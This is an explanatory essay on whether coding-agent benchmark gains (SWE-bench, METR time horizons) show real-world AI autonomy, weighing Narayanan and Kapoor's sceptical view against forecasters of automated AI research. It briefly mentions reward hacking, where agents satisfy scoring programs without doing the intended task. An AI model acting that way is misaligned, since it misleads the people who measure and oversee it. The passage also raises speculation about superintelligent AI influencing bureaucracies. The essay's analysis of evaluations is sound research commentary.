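# Do coding-agent benchmark gains show rising real-world AI autonomy?

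## What do coding-agent benchmarks measure, and what is the dispute?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs programs in a loop until it marks the task as done. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of bug reports and feature requests from real open-source software projects. The best model resolved about 2% of them in October 2023, and by mid-2026 the best models resolved about 95% of a cleaned-up subset.

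Some forecasters see that rise, along with similar trends, as a sign that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who began working on the question at Princeton University, argue that the scores are much weaker evidence of what AI can do unaided. Judging between these views requires knowing what an agent does during a test and how its work is scored.

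### From a bug report to a patch

In late 2024, Anthropic published a typical run by its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The model received a bug report and a copy of the project's code from just before its developers fixed the bug. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It first looked through the project's folders, then wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, ran it, and got the error described in the report. Next it changed the source code and ran the script again to check whether the error was gone. After 12 steps it submitted its patch (the set of changed lines), which passed the benchmark's tests. Some other runs took more than 100 turns, and some ended only because the model had reached the limit on how much text it can take in at once.

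A language model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends the prompt, extracts the command from the model's reply, runs it and puts the output into the next prompt. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scaffold with a file viewer that shows at most 100 lines at a time, a search command that asks for a narrower query when there are more than 50 hits, and an editor that discards changes with syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, solved 18% of a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with this scaffold and 11% with an ordinary command line. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a low score may only mean that the scaffold was poorly designed.

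### How an issue becomes a test item

SWE-bench draws on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or ask for features in public posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. They then ran the tests with and without the human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

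One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The agent gets a bug report and SymPy's code as it stood before the repair. According to the report, the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent never sees the human developer's test, which runs kernS on that expression and checks the result. This test fails on the old code and must pass after the agent's edit. Other tests already pass and must keep passing, which catches edits that fix kernS but break something else. If any of these tests fails, the agent gets no credit for the task. The headline score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

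The average issue is 195 words long, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes 33 lines in one or two files. Much of the difficulty is in finding the few lines to change. Whoever runs the benchmark also has to stop the agent from finding the human fix, which is in the project's later history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how one independent evaluator prevents this by cutting off network access and deleting all history after the date of the issue.

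Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had complained that a setting had no effect. A fix could pass the hidden test only if it issued a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled in a discussion the agent could not read. To filter out such cases, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. This removed 68% of the tasks, a rate OpenAI itself thought overzealous. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

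The developers also estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the Verified tasks and more than an hour for only 45. The sample is also narrow because two projects supply more than half of the 2,294 original tasks. According to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), 850 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and 386 from SymPy.

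### How far the scores have risen

In the first published result, from October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 1.96% without an agent. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote a patch in one go. In March 2024, SWE-agent reached 12.47% with GPT-4 Turbo. Nearly all of that gain came from putting a model in a loop with tools rather than from a better model, since Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.31% in the older one-shot setup.

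Part of the next jump in scores came from a change in the test. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified set. A single trend line from 2% to 95% therefore combines scores from two different tests.

The set of tasks stays fixed from that point, which makes scores easier to compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% in late 2024. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced 65% with a scaffold of 100 lines of Python, which suggests that by then most of the performance came from the models rather than the scaffolds. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models having seen solutions in training.

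Scores still kept rising. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 80.8% for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Mythos Preview kept a wide lead after tasks that any of the models might have memorised were removed. In June it reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. The improvement since 2024 is too large and consistent to be an artefact, though the last few points are hard to interpret.

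### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a test measures what it is taken to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, illustrates it with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well has shown that it can solve problems of this sort, but not that it could solve the same problems with large, awkward numbers, which language models struggle with.

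SWE-bench is better than most benchmarks by this standard. Every SWE-bench task is a change that a real user once wanted, whereas fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Apart from its faulty tests, SWE-bench is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can make small, fairly well-described repairs to popular Python projects. It is a much weaker measure of autonomy, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it covers only a narrow part of what the company tracks as autonomy.

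Autonomy is how much of a real piece of work, from unclear request to accepted result, an AI completes without human help. On a SWE-bench task, people have done a good share of the work before the agent starts. Somebody noticed the fault and wrote it up. Maintainers agreed that it was worth fixing. The benchmark's builders set up a machine on which the code runs, and a developer wrote the tests that define success. Once the agent has finished, nobody has to maintain its code. Between a high score and an AI that speeds up research there are at least these steps:

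1. Passing tests: the agent's change satisfies checks that somebody else has written. SWE-bench records this and nothing further.
2. Acceptable work: the people responsible for the project would take the change, which means that it also has to be readable, fit the rest of the code and handle cases the tests miss.
3. Dependable work: the agent behaves consistently, signals when it is likely to be wrong and keeps its errors small, so that nobody has to check everything it does.
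4. Work whose goal is unclear: deciding what would count as success is part of the task.
5. A whole job: the agent carries a project through over days or weeks, including the parts that involve other people, accounts, forms and changes of plan.
6. Faster research: the agent's work makes AI research as a whole go faster, although research also needs experiments, computing power and good choices about what to try.

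The order is rough, and an agent can be further along on a later step than on an earlier one. For example, Anthropic reported Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% score but also said that for reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services running, the model "still cannot be left alone in a production environment". It often mistook correlation for causation and failed to change course when another explanation fitted better. Yet the engineers also called it a step change at collecting the first evidence about a fault, and at navigating an unfamiliar set-up when the desired outcome was clear. Nobody would have predicted this mix of strengths and weaknesses from a single score for bug fixes.

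### The two positions

Trend forecasters extrapolate benchmark scores and related measures to predict a date for automated AI research, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. Their argument depends on how fast these measures are improving, so it can hold even if SWE-bench is a poor measure of autonomy. Agents have reached high scores on one benchmark after another. Their time horizon has also grown fast; this is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with longer and more realistic tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though OpenAI also judged about 30% of the tasks broken. If growth of this kind continues, agents will at some point handle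 projects that take people months, and much of AI research consists of such projects. AI could then build better AI, which would in turn build better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. On this view, a gap between scores and real work may delay automated AI research but gives little reason to expect that it will never come.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal general-purpose technology, whose effects arrive as fast as people and organisations change. Their doubts about benchmark scores start with how benchmarks are made. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis, Narayanan and colleagues point out that a benchmark task has to be precisely specified and automatically checkable, which also lets developers train a model on it directly. Scores would then rise fastest on the work that is easiest to score, while messy work with unclear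 goals goes largely unmeasured. They also warn that benchmarks can understate ability, for instance when an agent fails because a website requires visitors to prove they are human.

Both camps accept that capabilities are rising quickly, but they disagree about what follows. Kapoor and colleagues write that agents are "improving drastically" in average accuracy, that people with very different views of AI expect current benchmarks to be saturated soon, and that society needs early warning of abilities that may soon be widespread. Forecasters expect the same general improvement in models to make agents better at producing acceptable work, working dependably and eventually doing research, with some delay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect separate obstacles along the way, including some within organisations that better models do not remove.

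## Why do Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scores show autonomy?

Narayanan and Kapoor make their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and expect AI to change society over decades, as those did. Most of the essay is about the economy, risks and policy, but it also discusses benchmarks because Narayanan and Kapoor think misreading them has led some people to expect a sudden economic transformation.

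### The argument, step by step

The essay presents a worldview rather than a proof, but the part about benchmarks amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in AI methods differs from progress in AI applications. A method is a general technique, such as the large language model. An application is a product that somebody can use to do a job.
2. Benchmarks measure methods, because they leave out the parts of a job that a program cannot grade.
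3. A useful application has to be reliable, and developers often learn how to make it reliable only by running it in the real world.
4. Applications transform an industry only after people and organisations change how they work, which took decades with earlier technologies.
5. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to what AI will do in the world.

Methods and applications are the first two of four stages that Narayanan and Kapoor adapt from research on how innovations spread. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave each stage its own yardstick:

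| Stage | Example | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation, meaning products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps people |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation of organisations and laws | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Under this scheme, a SWE-bench score is evidence about the first row only. Finding out whether a coding agent is useful requires watching professionals use it on realistic work.

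The essay's main example is the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying memorised information, which language models are good at. They also compare sorting requests by area of law, which is easy to grade because it has clear right answers, with preparing a legal filing, where there is no single right answer and good lawyers disagree about strategy. Automating the filings would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from cases like this that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complex work that professionals do.

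The complaint about memorised knowledge applies only partly to coding agents, because SWE-bench tasks come from real users rather than an examiner. The complaint about grading applies more fully, since a test can check whether a function still crashes but not whether the repair was worth making. The essay supports the generalisation with examples rather than measurements, so it gives a reason to expect a gap between scores and real work but no estimate of its size.

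Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate why reliability takes time by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and developers could only widen the trials slowly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her piece with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra separates the delay of waiting for data from the delay that arises because people may not want to be test subjects. A further delay comes from knowledge that organisations never write down, which an AI may have to learn separately in each company.

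The comparison with self-driving cars is the weakest part of the argument when applied to coding. *Lab vs. Life*, an independent commentary on the essay, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor assume the self-driving pattern will hold across many domains. Coding looks more like chess than driving, because an agent can run a program thousands of times on a spare machine and a failed test hurts nobody. The essay's own reasoning therefore implies that agents should improve quickly at the part of software work that tests can check, and they have.

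The evidence for slow adoption is mostly historical. Factories benefited little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Installing electric motors was not enough, and the gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

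### A claim about agents and a claim about society

Narayanan and Kapoor make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that high scores overstate how much real work AI agents can do without help. The second is that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. The second does not depend on the first, because they say their case for slow impact would stand "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Other writers also separate the two. According to *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, automation of the economy has to get through court cases, regulation and old computer systems however fast the models improve.

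Evidence against one claim can therefore leave the other unaffected. Suppose an agent took over all the work on a company's billing software, from asking the accountants about their needs to maintaining the code for a year. That would be evidence against the claim about agents, but hospitals and courts might still take twenty years to trust such a system. Or suppose that firms reorganised themselves around today's agents within two years. That would refute the claim about society, even if people still had to check everything the agents did.

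Forecasts of automated AI research depend mostly on the claim about agents. That research happens inside a few companies that can use a new model the day it is ready, so the history of electrification is weak evidence about how quickly they will adopt one.

The view is also partly a recommendation, which makes both claims harder to test. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that full automation is only one direction AI could take, and that too much research pursues it at the expense of tools that help people work better. If companies took this advice, they would keep people involved in some work that agents could do alone. Observers would then see little autonomy for reasons unrelated to the agents' ability.

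### How the view has changed since April 2025

Two weeks before the essay came out, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Readers treated the two texts as opposites. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restated the core of their thesis. They argued that a long causal chain connects better AI to effects on society, that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that people can intervene at many points in that chain. They called this "a very weak claim", and many readers found it almost tautological.

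*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* appeared shortly after OpenAI's GPT-5, which had disappointed many people and sent new readers to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood it. The essay predicts slow impact even if capabilities keep rising, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to it. They also wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that achieving it would not lead to superintelligence anyway because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

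By the following summer that footnote had moved into the headline claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, with recursive self-improvement as his example. He also gave a more detailed account of why better coding agents had not replaced software engineers. He divides their work into three layers:

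- Decide: understand what customers need, write the specification and plan.
- Execute: write and debug the code.
- Deliver: test, integrate and maintain the software, and understand it well enough to answer for it.

Agents are reducing the time spent on the execute layer (coding and debugging), which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. Taken literally, that figure limits the speed-up to 1.5 times, because a project would still take two thirds as long if agents cut this time to zero and the rest stayed the same. He thinks the other two layers, deciding and delivering, are if anything growing. But the limit holds only if agents cannot do much of the deciding and delivering, which is part of what is in dispute. SWE-bench cannot help settle this because it tests the execute layer almost exclusively.

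In the same talk, Narayanan separated recursive self-improvement from three things people often expect to follow from it: humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of the four implies any of the others. The term "recursive self-improvement" also covers a wide range. At the modest end, a model proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. Narayanan calls this glorified hyperparameter search (hyperparameters are settings developers choose before training). At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of every researcher in the world whose ideas feed into better models. He expects near-term versions to improve what a program can check, such as speed and efficiency, much more than creativity. On the idea that superintelligence would cure diseases, he pointed out that new treatments need clinical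 trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

Narayanan suggested, as a hypothesis, that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except possibly in narrow areas such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Four months later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is evidence against Narayanan's claim, at least for mathematics. It is weaker evidence against the distinction between verifiable and open-ended work, because a computer can check a proof.

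### From delegated tasks to faster progress

Narayanan made his most precise statement about automated research in a short note in September 2026. Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its AI research and development its models were doing, and some readers thought it showed the start of an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in AI ability. Narayanan answered that "task delegation ≠ task automation ≠ process automation ≠ faster progress". He also distinguished faster progress from recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement from an intelligence explosion.

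Each step towards autonomy can happen without the next, as an imaginary AI lab illustrates. A researcher who asks an agent to write the code for an experiment, and then checks it, has delegated a task. If the agent gets the code right without anybody checking, the lab has automated the task. To automate the process, agents would also have to choose the experiment, notice odd results, persuade a colleague to give up some computing time and decide what to try next. Even then, the lab might run ten times as many experiments and learn only slightly more from them. If it did make faster progress, people might still be setting the direction. And if AI built its own successor without people, each round of improvement could still be smaller than the one before.

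Narayanan expects these gaps to matter in practice. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code. He says they ship somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in research, and predicts that automating even every task would bring no abrupt change in most cognitive jobs. People can hand over whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they still have to do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He also cites what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

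The note shows that nobody can infer an intelligence explosion from a chart of automated tasks, but it does not show that the later steps will be slow. Automating tasks is different from speeding up progress, yet a lab that automates most of its tasks may well speed up as a result. Narayanan also makes a large concession by setting aside his own team's finding that agents lack creativity and judgment in open-ended research, because AI "could" overcome those limits in the near future. His case then depends on there always being work between the tasks that needs a person.

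In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit based on the framework, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The lab will study how AI progresses and what holds back its effects. They place it between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. In medicine, for instance, they agree that clinical trials are the bottleneck, but they also want to ask how to make trials faster.

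Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to "continue improving quickly" and put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on their research agenda. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and their first tests suggest that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor hardly changed their claim about society between the essay and this announcement, but they narrowed their claim about agents. In April 2025 they described a gap between self-contained coding problems and real software engineering in general. By late 2026 they accepted that agents write much of the world's new code, and their doubts centred on judgment, open-ended research and the work that connects one task to the next. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it leaves them with less of their original argument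 against the forecasters.

### Can AI do its own adoption work?

A capable AI agent might be able to redesign the office it works in, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, makes a similar argument in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He writes that AI is so general and in some ways so humanlike that people can fit it into their work with almost no effort, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised prediction software, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. He thinks the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious.

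Alexander also questions the limit on AI's pace that the essay infers from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while the cars took decades because AI learns much less from each hour on the road. He sees no reason why that should remain true. His most important point for automated research is that AI companies are lightly regulated, are skilled at using AI, and already use their latest models internally. He adds that once they have superintelligence, they could use it to remove other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

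Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to AI is not the same as use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% shows how much the result depends on the question asked, and neither figure measures how often AI changed a treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor further argue that AI tends to speed up parts of a workflow that were never the bottleneck. The real obstacles can persist for decades at enormous cost. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century.

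These replies are convincing for hospitals and air traffic control, but they do little to answer the point about AI companies, where no regulator or reluctant profession delays the use of a new model. For those companies, Narayanan has to rely on the argument in his September note that essential work will remain between the tasks. Whether AI can learn that work too is a question about capability. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the entire debate depends on whether AI can do everything a person can, including managing other AIs, and has not yet heard why it couldn't. That is too strong for the whole economy, where laws and liability would still matter, but it describes the disagreement about AI research well.

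### Does the view fit any result?

Critics also suspect that no result could count against the framework. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to change their views because of GPT-5 or because of a breakthrough, and called their thesis almost tautological. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal". The writer had heard Narayanan describe a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, and wondered what would count as abnormal.

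Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept the complaint about the word "normal". They write in the guide that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, but it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to the history of technology. They do not sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and they have worked with their critics on indicators that could show which view is right.

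Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong. In their 2025 essay, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their prediction that full task automation will bring no discontinuity is also testable. But their general framework is compatible with almost any benchmark result. If even a breakthrough in capabilities would not count against it, the framework gives no reason to think that one won't happen.

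The phrase "unless and until" causes a further problem because it makes an exception to the framework only for a discontinuity, which the *AI 2027* forecasters do not predict. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay by both groups, says the forecasters expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. If progress accelerated smoothly but very fast, the forecasters would be right, yet Narayanan could still say that no discontinuity had occurred. To prevent this, he would have to state what speed of progress would count as an exception to his framework.

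### Direction and speed

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism but thinks it proves less than its audience may hope. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving fast and do not assume that human abilities are beyond machines. He contrasts them with people who expect recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world within a few years.

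Williams writes that none of the sceptics' arguments is conclusive, so the sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts might be right. At their strongest, the arguments show that AI research will speed up less, superintelligence will be more uneven and society will change more gradually than the enthusiasts expect, but not that AI is heading in a different direction. He adds that the enthusiasts have the better record of forecasting capabilities. In 2022, a group of forecasters with proven track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

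Williams's verdict fits Narayanan and Kapoor's current view, since they also expect rapid gains. It also shows that the forecasters still have to justify their dates for automated AI research. A date is a claim about speed, and people can agree that agents are becoming more autonomous without agreeing on how fast.

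## How is a model's time horizon measured, and how fast has it grown?

The main evidence on that speed is the time horizon, a measure developed at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled human that long. By November 2026, the time horizon of leading models was about a working week.

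Both figures are human working times, which METR uses to measure task difficulty. They don't measure how long an agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From a set of tasks to one number

METR starts by collecting tasks. The original ones took people between 1 second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and all involved software engineering or research. One of the longer tasks is to rewrite part of a Python program to run on a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

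Each task must be self-contained and clearly specified, with a result that a program can score. It must also be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems would not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, since each repair may expose a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

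Next, METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be 4.7 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

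The agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and how much text it can process. Reviewers correct the scores when they find reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

Agents fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the time succeeded almost always on tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about 4 hours. To summarise this pattern, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each model's results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty. The formula is:

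p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the model's record of passes and failures. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half whatever the slope, so h is called the 50% horizon.

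In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Suppose that its slope is 1. For a task that takes a person 80 minutes, t/h is 0.25, so p is 1/1.25, or 80%. For a task of 640 minutes, t/h is 2 and p is 1/3. A slope of 2 would give the same horizon but a sharper drop around it:

| Human time | Chance of success if b = 1 | Chance of success if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 91% | 99% |
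| 80 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours 40 minutes | 33% | 20% |
| 21 hours 20 minutes | 20% | 6% |

Success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length, which the curve doesn't show. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it originally estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% chance of success mostly reflects uncertainty about which kind of task the agent has been given, rather than randomness between attempts at the same task.

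### How fast the horizon has doubled

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1. It enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then compared the doubling times under both versions:

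| Models released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the original paper's "seven months" doubling time. The new version reuses the old estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not retest. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days.

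Growth is faster in recent years under both versions, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration, but they did change its size. The second estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter than the first, although both cover mostly the same models. Switching to the new suite cut the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

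The scaffold also affects the estimate. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both its own testing software and Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes with METR's software to 164 with Inspect, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. These differences are well within the margins of error, but they show that a half-hour gap between two models means little.

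A tenfold increase in the horizon can also be much easier from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

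This matters for the trend because models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Some of the growth between them came easily, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 probably makes progress look faster than it was for the same reason. The easy stretch cannot explain the later growth, which was all above 30 minutes. The estimate rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which is 2.4 doublings of a little under four months each.

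### The shortage of long tasks

As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks that the models could not do. With the original suite, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. The extra long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 cut this to 2.3 times, for an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. The interval widened again with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

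Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

A simplified calculation shows why the estimate becomes so unstable near the top of the scale. With a slope of 1, METR's formula makes the horizon equal to a task's length multiplied by the odds of success, p/(1 − p). If a model attempts 19 ten-hour tasks once each, solving 9 gives it a horizon of 9 hours, and solving 10 gives it about 11 hours. Solving 17 gives it 85 hours, and solving 18 gives it 180, so one more success now adds 95 hours instead of about two. The actual fit also uses shorter tasks, but those help little once a model solves nearly all of them.

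METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the chart could show only that models at that level had long horizons.

### How good are the human times?

Time Horizon 1.1 included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates of how long a person would take. The part of the scale that matters most for the newest models therefore relies mostly on these estimates.

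Measured times are uncertain too, because people work at very different speeds. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include this uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 12 hours could really be 5 or 28. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, although a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. Counting these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

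METR also times people who have never seen the code before. It acknowledges that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in a normal job, and suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. This overestimate makes agents look better against experienced staff, whereas leaving out failed attempts makes them look worse.

Doubling times are much more robust than horizons. They changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same.

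Errors that depend on the length of the task would be more serious. If experts overestimate the time for very long tasks, recent growth looks faster than it is. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks look too short and growth looks too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test the second possibility and asked METR for the data. The evidence for exponential growth in horizons is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours, but the exact pace for the longest tasks still depends on guesses about how long they take humans.

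### The November 2026 update

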